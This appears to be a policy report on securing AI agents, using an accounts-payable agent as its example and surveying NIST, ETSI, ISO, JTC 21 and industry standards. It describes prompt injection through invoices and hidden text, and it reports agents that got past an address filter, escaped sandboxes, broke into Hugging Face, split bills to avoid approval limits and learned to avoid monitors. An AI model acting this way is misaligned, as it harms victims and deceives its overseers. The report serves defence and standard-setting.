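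Map-reduce suits this agent well because each invoice is a separate job and software can reject any output that is not a number in the right format. A hostile invoice then affects only its own entry and cannot redirect another invoice's payment. An assessor could confirm from the design that the model reading the invoices has no tools.

These protections make agents less flexible, a tradeoff Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept deliberately. They consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. If they are right, a standard may have to restrict the kinds of jobs an agent can do as well as how developers build it.

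Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The accounts-payable agent has all three because it reads strangers' emails, consults financial records and sends money. The company could accept invoices only from known senders, but a fraudster may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. Restricting payments to approved accounts suits the work better, and resembles Meta's example of an email agent that can write only to trusted recipients.

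An auditor could apply the rule using little more than a list of the agent's inputs and tools. But the rule covers only the most serious results of prompt injection, and Meta states that it does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that makes payments and reads only internal records would comply, but could still split a bill to stay under the approval limit.

### Isolation and network limits

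Isolation limits the damage when other protections fail. The company could run the agent in a sandbox with no access to other departments' files, and keep the payment credential on a different machine. A network allowlist would let the agent connect only to the mail server, the purchasing ledger and the payment service. Even an attacker who took over the agent completely could not use it to contact any other system.

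This guarantee depends on a sandbox without exploitable flaws and a filter that covers every kind of traffic. The OpenAI agent that got past an address filter in September showed how a filter can miss some traffic. Data can also leak through permitted connections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where a prompt-injected agent can still send out confidential data in a plausible message. The accounts-payable agent needs email to query invoices, so its mail tool should also check recipients.

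Isolation usually reduces the number of tasks completed only slightly. In a case study of an agent that analyses databases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judged that running the agent's code in a sandbox would not make it less useful, though data could still leak through the agent's answers.

### Approval, records and shutdown

Human approval can catch what fixed rules miss, such as an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. It works only if the reviewer has time and accurate information. The approval screen should show the account and purchase order from the company's records rather than the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent could write a falsely reassuring one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful reviewers can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

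Repeated requests make this worse. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in ten, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 bad requests gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a hijacked agent that could keep asking for approval, with no monitor to filter its requests. The agent eventually carried out a severe action in every episode, and still did so in 92.6% of episodes when they assumed the reviewer never tired. Automatic refusal after a fixed number of requests limited this risk.

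In the same simulation, asking a person to approve severe actions added no protection beyond a strict monitor, which had already blocked them. Having a person review permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut the average harm by 62%, but required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. At that rate, a department that handles 1,000 invoices a month would have to answer about 570 requests. The reviewers' error rates were assumed, so these figures show how the parts interact but do not predict how real staff would perform.

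Label tracking can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. With one model on AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues counted about 48 approvals across the completed tasks when the agent had to ask before every consequential action. Asking only when a label check failed reduced this to about 32, and FIDES reduced it to about 19, with similar task completion. The researchers also let a person endorse a whole document, so that one decision about a to-do list can replace ten approvals. That would be risky for invoices, because a clerk who endorses an email also endorses any hidden text in it. Kolluri and colleagues assume the person would notice an attack.

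Approval rules can also weaken over time. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that gradually relax confirmation requirements and raise thresholds, until the system has high-risk authority but still has the controls of a cautious pilot project. A standard could prevent some of this by requiring a new review whenever a firm raises an agent's payment limit.

Records make such changes visible. For each decision, Joshi and colleagues' prototype stores the rule that applied and a digital fingerprint of the policy in force, so an investigator can tell which rules the agent was under. New entries do not overwrite old ones, but nothing in the log shows whether someone has altered it. A tamper-evident log solves this by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. Any later change can then be detected, provided a separate system holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. The log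 still cannot prevent a payment, and someone has to read it to notice a problem.

Shutdown must also work from outside the agent. An operator stops the agent's software, cancels its delegation at the authorisation server and freezes pending payments. Five-minute tokens help because any still in circulation soon expire. None of this recovers a completed transfer. Suppliers also go unpaid until staff take over, so a company that has never practised manual payment may hesitate to shut the agent down.

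These measures are at very different stages of development. The experts whose rankings inform the agenda by Gekker and colleagues considered permission frameworks for agents something the field still has to develop, and ranked them third in importance among AI security priorities.

| Measure | What it guarantees if its assumptions hold | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived delegated credentials | A stolen token has little use, and each action traces to a person | An authorisation server and a defined scope for each task | Established for web services, newer for agents |
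| Policy checks in ordinary code | No action outside the written rules | About 3 percentage points of completed tasks for Progent on AgentDojo | Established engines, but policies for agents are mostly research |
| Information-flow control, including CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add actions or supply protected details | From 7 percentage points to more than half of completed tasks | Research prototypes |
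| Design patterns | Untrusted text has only the influence that the chosen pattern allows | The agent can do fewer kinds of work | Published design advice |
| Rule of Two | No unsupervised session combines all three risky properties | Restricted functions or human supervision | One company's published framework |
| Isolation and allowlists | No contact with unlisted systems | Set-up and upkeep, with little loss of function | Long established |
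| Human approval | A person decides on selected actions, though not always correctly | 0.57 requests per task in one simulation | Common in products, with little evidence on real reviewers |
| Tamper-evident logs | Later alterations are detectable | Storage, and staff to read them | Established technique |
| External shutdown | No new actions once the credentials have expired | Work stops until staff take over | Established components that each company has to rehearse |

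## What have United States agencies written?

In 2025 and 2026, United States agencies recommended many of these protections, almost always in non-binding documents. NIST, which wrote or co-wrote most of these documents, does not license products or fine companies, so its guidance takes effect only when others adopt it. The clearest example is Special Publication (SP) 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems. When NIST revised the catalogue, Biometric Update predicted that the changes would influence federal agencies' compliance programmes and the practices of contractors that follow NIST's standards.

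The NIST centre that works on agents began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its main duties stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. CAISI evaluates models, writes guidance on AI security and works with industry on voluntary standards.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from May, uses the old name, and the centre's October publication uses the new one. The executive order on terminology came in September, between the two. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which gives "super intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives to "artificial intelligence".

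### Questions and a programme of work

CAISI published its request for information on agent security in January 2026. It asked about the risks that arise when a model's output controls software, and left out weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty sign-in code. It limited the inquiry to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The accounts-payable agent qualifies because it moves money, but a chatbot that only answers questions about invoices would not. Respondents could comment on threats, defences, how to measure security, and how to restrict and monitor the environments where agents run.

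In February, CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has three parts:

- support for standards that industry leads, and for US leadership in international standards bodies
- support for open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents connect to tools and to each other
- research on agent security and identity

The research is mainly about security, but the other two parts are also meant to make different companies' agents work together. The initiative is a plan for producing standards, so a company cannot comply with it.

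### Control overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also adapting documents that security staff already use. Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. The control on account management requires an organisation to review its accounts but lets it choose how often. An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system, explains how they apply and can fill in the blanks. An overlay for agents might count the accounts-payable agent as an account holder and require someone to review its permissions every 90 days.

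NIST proposed a set of AI overlays in August 2025. Two of them concern agents, one for organisations that run a single agent and one for those that run several together. Multi-agent systems need extra controls because one agent's output becomes another's input. If an attacker corrupts an accounts-payable agent's list of paid invoices, a cash-forecasting agent that uses the list will work from false figures even though nobody has attacked it directly.

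NIST's first detailed overlay outline, in January 2026, covered predictive AI, not agents. It is uncertain whether NIST had issued a full draft of either agent overlay by December.

The Cyber AI Profile is based on a different document, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve and leaves the choice of controls open. One outcome is that an organisation defines, enforces and reviews access permissions in line with least privilege. The profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, suggests which outcomes to prioritise when securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It is also uncertain whether a later version has replaced that draft. A finance company could use the profile to find gaps in its security programme, but it would still have to decide which permissions the accounts-payable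 agent needs.

### The agent identity project

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds demonstrations with industry, proposed a project on agent identity in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the project's concept paper covered agents that use tools to take actions. The concept paper excluded language models on their own and systems that only retrieve documents to improve a model's answers. It also listed existing standards the project could build on, including OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with limited permissions.

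Some of the paper's questions have no obvious answer even for the accounts-payable agent. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked whether an agent should keep one identity permanently or receive a new one for each task. A permanent identity makes it easier to trace the agent's payments over a year, but a thief could do less with an identity that lasts for only one task. NIST also asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's credentials, and whether its permissions should change as it works.

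More than 600 responses followed. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need the identity foundation that people and ordinary software already have. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the post's warning about a return to bad habits. Companies were sharing credentials between agents, relying on tokens that never change, granting overly broad access and asking people for too many approvals.

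*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October and sets out ten principles. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should take part in decisions when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should be set separately from its decisions about what to attempt, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

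Together, the tenets describe much the same arrangement as the token exchange for the $4,200 invoice. NIST holds that no single tenet is enough to prevent a confused deputy attack. Prevention requires delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

The tenets appear in a blog post, not a draft standard, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully satisfy all of them. NIST plans to run demonstrations for companies and consumers, and then publish a practice guide in its SP 1800 series. Guides in that series describe a working example in enough detail for other organisations to copy, so this one could turn the tenets into specific configurations.

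### The October 2026 key practices

On 16 October, in response to the summer's incidents, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most specific text so far, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. He also reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. This estimate is a guess, and companies disclosed only roughly 30 cases.

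CISA and the NSA wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with allied agencies earlier in the year. The National Law Review overlooks it when describing the October document as the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents. The October document is narrower and more technically detailed. Its ten practices follow the course of an incident.

| Stage | Key practices | One recommended step |
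|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Limit the agent's network access to an allowlist and route it through a monitored gateway |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep a record of the actions that controls rejected, as well as those the agent completed |
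| Recover | 7. Verified containment before restarting | Replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify everyone whose systems the agent exploited, including those who were not its final target |

Anyone who responds to cyber attacks would recognise most of these steps, but the agencies are unusual in treating the developer's own agent as a likely intruder. They advise developers to design controls that assume agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also advise developers to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and to look for places where an agent could leave a copy of itself or run a model unobserved. Such controls might have hindered the 1,200 OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board.

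The agencies also caution against relying on AI monitors alone. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their agents, because people cannot read so much data. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident, that models from a different family cross-check the analysis, and that developers treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor reading it. Their caution is sensible because adaptive attacks easily defeated the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

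When a developer repairs a model after an incident during training, the repair can itself teach the model something, a problem that ordinary software does not have. For example, if a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it breaking out of its sandbox, the model might learn to avoid the monitor instead of staying inside. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. They do not claim that anyone has a reliable method for this.

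### What counts as a control incident

The later stages all depend on whether an agent's "uninstructed" actions amount to an "SI control incident". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed it. An incident can compromise implicit controls as well as explicit ones. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the accounts-payable agent split an invoice to stay under its limit and the payment tool refused the second half, the company could reasonably record a near-miss.

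A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, while a control incident comes from an AI system. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without a break-in, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment with a credential it properly holds.

Prompt injection is probably excluded because it requires a different response from a control incident. Responders to an injection need to find the attacker's text and close the route by which it arrived, while responders to a control incident need to examine the model and check whether similar agents have done the same thing.

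For the accounts department, the exclusion mainly affects classification and reporting. Least privilege and network allowlists restrict an agent whether it has been hijacked or exceeds its authority unprompted. The diverted payment would also fall under the older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes violations of an organisation's security policies. But responders might have to investigate for days to learn whether hidden text caused the payment, and therefore which definition applies.

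The line between the two is also unclear when agents influence each other. Suppose one of OpenAI's agents decided to attack Hugging Face and another joined after reading its message. The first agent's conduct was uninstructed. Whether the second agent's was too depends on whether another agent can be an "adversarial source", a term the agencies do not define. The event would qualify either way, but the count of agents involved could differ greatly. Comparing incidents between companies will require a rule for this.

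### Outside victims and identity

Mitiga's co-founder made the main public criticism in TechRadar in December. He argues that the practices neglect both the outside organisations that agents break into and the accounts and credentials that agents use to get in (the identity layer). He also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection. Mitiga would gain if potential victims spent more on their own defences, but the argument has to be judged on the text.

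NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their voluntary incident practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA had most in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that are not public, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. An accounts department running a commercial product is therefore at the edge of the intended audience, and Hugging Face, as a victim, was outside it.

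The practices also include steps to help victims. Developers should set up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident, notify affected parties, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. A reporting channel could have shortened that gap, but only if Hugging Face had known which developer to contact. The practices offer little to an organisation that finds an intruder on its network and cannot tell whose agent it is, or whether it is an agent at all, so the criticism is fair on this point.

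The October document is weaker on identity. Its practices include least privilege and revoking any credentials an agent has obtained, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. NIST also has a whole project on identity, and published its ten identity tenets eleven days later. However, the tenets are for organisations that deploy agents. A victim can use them to tighten access to its own systems, but cannot make an outside developer follow them.

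### Revising the incident guide

Guidance for everyone else is supposed to come from a revision of SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response. The groundwork is Internal Report (IR) 8621, which summarises a workshop held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST announced the report on 2 November in a bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which lists the revision among the areas for future work, along with evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

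ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes three difficulties that participants raised, and all of them affect the accounts-payable agent:

- Conventional monitoring of networks, computers and sign-ins may miss a prompt injection. The diverted payment would look like a normal connection from the agent's server to the bank.
- Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that has access to several services. Participants wanted responders to be able to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions, wherever it happens to be running.
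- A model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. They need records from the time of the incident.

MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to study whether its guide to log management, SP 800-92, needs to cover events in an AI system's life cycle. The agency plans to set up a community of interest on AI incidents and to convene its AI consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. Members of that group had already commented on the key practices.

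None of this has a published deadline, and judging by the history of SP 800-61, it could take a while. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition. It replaced one from August 2012, and a year passed between its draft and its final version. NIST can move faster outside this process, since the key practices appeared about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. But those practices are for a narrow audience, while a general guide has to suit hospitals and small firms as well as AI developers.

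### Which texts an assessor could use

An assessor needs clauses that lead to a clear yes or no, and some of the key practices come close. An assessor could check the advice on network access by reading the allowlist, trying to reach an address that is not on it, and looking for the attempt in the gateway's log. But the agencies recommend a strict allowlist only "where possible", so a company could leave its agent on the open internet and claim that its tasks made a list impractical. The agencies also tell developers to "abide by good engineering practices", which an assessor cannot measure. They recommend clear instructions about the scope of a task as well. An assessor can easily confirm that such instructions exist, but Opus 5 broke one it was given, so their existence is little evidence of security.

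The replay in the recovery stage comes closest to a test. The developer runs the agent's recorded actions through the strengthened controls and checks whether the controls intervene. Because the actions are recorded, the result doesn't depend on the model behaving the same way twice. A pass shows that the controls would stop the same sequence, but an agent that varied its approach might still get through.

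Likewise, an assessor could check only some of the identity tenets as written. They could establish whether two agents share a credential or whether an agent can edit its own log, but they could not objectively judge whether access is "minimal" until someone writes down what the task requires.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it offers an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Closed, with responses summarised | Nothing, since it consists of questions |
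| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme announced in February 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems | Proposed in August 2025, with no confirmed final text | Potentially specific controls with values filled in |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025, with later status uncertain | Outcomes to aim for, with few measurable limits |
| Ten identity tenets | Published as a blog post, with a practice guide planned | A few checkable properties among general goals |
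| Key practices | Published as version 1.0, voluntary | Several checkable steps, with exceptions and no pass marks |
| IR 8621 | Final | Findings from a workshop, without requirements |
| SP 800-61 | Revision 3 final since April 2025, AI update planned | General recommendations on incident response |

By the end of 2026, the agencies had produced useful material but no standard for agent systems, in the sense of a set of agreed requirements. The overlays appear to be less advanced than the key practices, but they have the best chance of becoming a standard because NIST already publishes assessment procedures for the controls in SP 800-53, and many assessors know how to use them. Under those procedures, an assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests mechanisms. This would work for a rule that someone must review the agent's permissions every 90 days. It would not measure how often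 a hidden instruction in an invoice gets past the model, so NIST would have to add a different kind of test for that.

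## What have other standards bodies written?

ETSI, a recognised European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025. The standard contains "shall" clauses on AI security, whereas US agencies had published none for agent systems by the end of 2026. It covers AI systems in general and barely mentions agents. Most texts that deal directly with agents come from industry groups and offer advice. A separate standard meant to support the EU's AI Act is late.

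### ETSI's baseline

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles across five phases of an AI system's life. The last column applies one requirement from each phase to the accounts-payable agent.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | Give the agent only the permissions it needs on other systems |
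| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Test the agent before it handles real invoices |
| Deployment | Communication with users | Tell accounts staff how the agent can fail |
| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring | Log what the agent and its users do |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | Delete the agent's data and settings when the company retires it |

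Almost every principle names the parties mainly responsible for it. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control permissions on its data. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a company that builds its payment agent around a bought model is both developer and system operator. A company that buys a finished product shares the duties with the vendor, and without this division each could assume the other had tested the product.

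System operators "shall" test an AI system before they deploy it, but using independent testers is only a "should". A company could therefore let its own staff test the payment agent and still comply.

The "shall" clauses vary in how easily an assessor could check them. Under one provision, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An assessor can download the component, compute its hash and compare it with the published one, so any two laboratories would reach the same verdict.

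Another provision requires AI systems to be "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". The standard does not specify how skilled the attacker is, how many attempts the attacker gets or how many may succeed, and the provision cannot be tested until somebody does. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had scored well against fixed attacks, so two laboratories could reach opposite results for the same system under this clause.

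EN 304 223 does not define "agent" or "tool". Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text arrives through a document or web page, among the special risks of AI, but none of its provisions mentions the attack. The provision that comes closest to covering agents requires developers and operators to apply least privilege to an AI system's access to other systems, and to assess the risk of each permission.

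An assessor could list the accounts-payable agent's permissions and ask for the risk assessment. Whether the agent needs each permission depends on how the company has described the agent's job. The agent needs permission to make payments, so the company could comply with this provision and still have a payment tool that accepts any account number.

Companies also have some freedom in choosing controls. System operators must act on the risks they identify, but they may weigh the cost against their own tolerance for risk, so two companies with the same agent could use very different safeguards and both comply.

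TS 104 216, a companion text on assessing conformity, may narrow these differences. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that TS 104 216 was still in development shortly after ETSI published the standard.

Like ETSI's standard for consumer devices, EN 304 223 grew out of a UK government code of practice. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and upgraded it to a European Standard eight months later. European national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes mappings from its requirements to NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines, which could let a company reuse evidence gathered for one text when applying another.

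### The late standard for the AI Act

ETSI also presents EN 304 223 as support for the AI Act, but the European Commission asked two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that law. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) dates the request to May 2023. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

JTC 21's cyber security standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft three years later. DIN (2026), the German national standards body, published it for comment in May 2026 and accepted responses until 15 July. It is uncertain whether the committee had finished revising it by December.

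Another JTC 21 draft standard, on logging, was due to go out for comment in February 2025 but did so only in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Its forecast publication date is May 2027. If the cyber security draft takes as long to go from comment to publication, it will appear in mid-2027.

The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, the earliest of them to December 2027. *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian opinion piece in Digi.no by a member of JTC 21, explains that the delay was meant to leave time for the standards. If the cyber security standard is ready in mid-2027, as estimated, developers would have about six months to apply it before the first of those duties begins.

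JTC 21 has made faster progress on organisational requirements. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* shows that the vote on its quality-management standard closed in June 2026, with publication forecast for August. Experts may find it easier to agree on how a company should organise its work than on how well a product must resist attack, though one pair of standards is weak evidence for this.

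CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is more specific than ETSI's standard about attacks on models. It covers five kinds of problem, including poisoned training data and inputs crafted to cause mistakes, and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. It defines indirect prompt injection, but has only about a page on threats particular to generative AI, compared with about two on data poisoning alone.

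The draft also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on what testers should assume the attacker knows. A repeatable test needs both, and EN 304 223 lacks them. How useful these clauses are will depend on how precise the final wording is. Providers may replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify the change in their technical documentation. Assessors would then have to judge written justifications as well as test results, and they might disagree.

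The draft's scope is a bigger problem for agents. It leaves conventional cyber security to other standards, so it probably won't cover the payment credential or the network allowlist, although these limit what a hijacked agent can do. It also addresses interference by unauthorised third parties, so it wouldn't cover an agent that splits a payment on its own initiative. The draft is for high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not one, though its developer could apply the standard voluntarily.

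### ISO, the ITU and national bodies

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, have published two relevant documents. One is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI published in December 2023. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it requires an organisation to set policies, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. As with 27001, a company can be certified without anyone testing its AI agent against attacks, such as an invoice containing malicious instructions.

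ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's national standards body, gives the standard's publication date as 14 October 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, including prompt injection and model theft. The standard has about a page on each threat, describing how the attack works, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

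A company cannot be certified against 27090 because it is guidance. The commentary also criticises it for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. A security team could use 27090 to plan defences against hidden text in invoices, but would find little in it about an agent that exceeds its authority when no attacker is involved.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is at an earlier stage. Its Study Group 17 committee writes its security standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, which reports on a 2025 workshop, concluded that it was the right time to start standardising the security of multi-agent systems. It is uncertain whether Study Group 17 had approved a standard on the subject by December 2026.

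One useful design idea from the workshop's discussion was to decide which parts of an agent's behaviour to leave to the language model and which to put into code, including code that runs before the agent calls a tool. Speakers also warned against controlling agents as tightly as ordinary software modules, because an agent needs some freedom to choose its tools and their order. An assessor who wants repeatable results would do better to test the coded part.

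China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes the country's cyber security standards under government direction. Its requirements for generative AI services, which became a national standard in 2025, include numerical pass marks. In one test, assessors sample at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The test covers the content of answers, including political content that the state prohibits, and does not measure whether an agent can be hijacked. But it shows that a standards body can include a numerical pass mark for a language model in a standard. It is uncertain whether TC260 had finished a standard specific to agents by December 2026.

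In 2024, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide of practical measures for system owners to consider. Its addendum, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), extends both to agentic systems. The agency's page, dated 17 June 2026, presents the addendum as a text for public consultation. The addendum may help a finance company choose controls, but like the documents it extends, it does not set requirements.

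### Industry frameworks

Industry groups reacted to agents sooner than most formal bodies. In July 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an alliance of technology companies hosted by the standards organisation OASIS Open, published three principles. Agent systems should be:

- human-governed and accountable
- bounded and resilient
- transparent and verifiable

The coalition's explanation of the principles is more specific. The coalition recommends that humans set the rules and review high-risk or unusual actions instead of approving everything. It also asks developers to decide in advance how an agent should fail. For instance, if the accounts-payable agent cannot reach the purchasing ledger, it could stop completely or continue to read invoices without paying them. An assessor could check whether the company has made that choice. The coalition also uses the phrase "meaningful control"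 but doesn't say how to measure it.

OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list starts with goal hijacking and also includes tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and memory poisoning. Its last entry, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their intended function, so the list includes some failures that the ISO and JTC 21 texts neglect. Developers can use it to check a threat model for obvious gaps. But the list does not specify how much protection is enough, so a claim to comply with it has no fixed meaning.

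The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, adapts an existing catalogue, as NIST is doing with its overlays. Many companies already use the CIS Controls, a prioritised set of safeguards, and CIS's companion guides apply them to agents and to the protocol that connects agents to tools. One safeguard is an inventory of accounts, which for an agent system would include every credential the agent can use. An assessor could compare the inventory with the credentials that actually work, so this safeguard is easier to check than a general principle. The comparison would not show whether the agent uses those credentials properly.

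### Protocols as standards

A protocol can enforce some security through how products connect. The most widely used protocol for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and later transferred to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. In MCP's terms, the email connector and the payment service would each be a server, and the agent's software would connect to both as a client.

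MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. Since a revision in June 2025, a server that uses them must check that each token was issued for that server, and must not pass a client's token on to another service. If an attacker controlled the email connector and obtained the agent's token for it, the payment service would refuse that token because it was issued for a different server.

An assessor can easily test this rule by sending the payment service a valid token meant for the email connector and seeing whether the service rejects it. The test does not involve the language model, so the result does not vary with the wording of an attack.

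But the rules cover only a small part of the problem. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a product can support the protocol without it. Even if a developer follows every rule, the agent can still become a confused deputy.

The IETF is working on how an agent proves who it is and whom it represents. Participants have proposed that agents use OAuth and existing methods for identifying software. Most of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless someone renews them. A vendor may advertise that its product follows such a draft, but the draft does not represent IETF consensus. It is uncertain whether the IETF had completed any agent-specific standard by December 2026.

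### Who reaches agreement, and how

The way a body reaches agreement affects how quickly it publishes and whose interests the text reflects. In ISO, national standards bodies send experts to draft a text and then vote on it, with one vote for each country. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) shows that a full draft was open for comment until July 2025, and publication took another 15 months. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes ISO's slow pace to the effort of aligning everyone involved. The standard has international standing, but by the time it appeared, companies were already deploying agents that hardly existed when the work began.

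CEN and CENELEC also work through national bodies. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in November 2025. Consumer, trade union and small-business organisations took part, which gives them a voice. But drafting takes years of regular meetings, and a large technology company can more easily pay someone to attend them all.

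This raises the risk of capture, in which the companies that will have to comply shape the requirements to suit themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about the process, and the EU's ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2025. According to an ombudsman document, the Commission explained that JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant list only with participants. In November 2026, the ombudsman called on the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The closed minutes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether companies have captured the committee, though they don't prove that this has happened.

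Companies can join ETSI directly, and Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes* (2026) reports that it has more than 900 member organisations in 64 countries. National bodies still comment and vote before a text becomes a European Standard. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that groups representing consumers, the environment, workers and small businesses can comment too. The procedure took only three months for EN 304 223, partly because the UK government had already drafted the underlying code and consulted widely on it.

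Governments also disagree about who should be allowed to take part. A proposed EU law would exclude suppliers that the Commission designates as high-risk from work on the cyber security standards the Commission requests. ETSI objects that those companies could still influence the international versions of the same standards, while Europe would lose influence over them. ETSI has an interest in keeping its members and its role, but its objection is plausible because the EU's exclusion would not bind ISO or the ITU.

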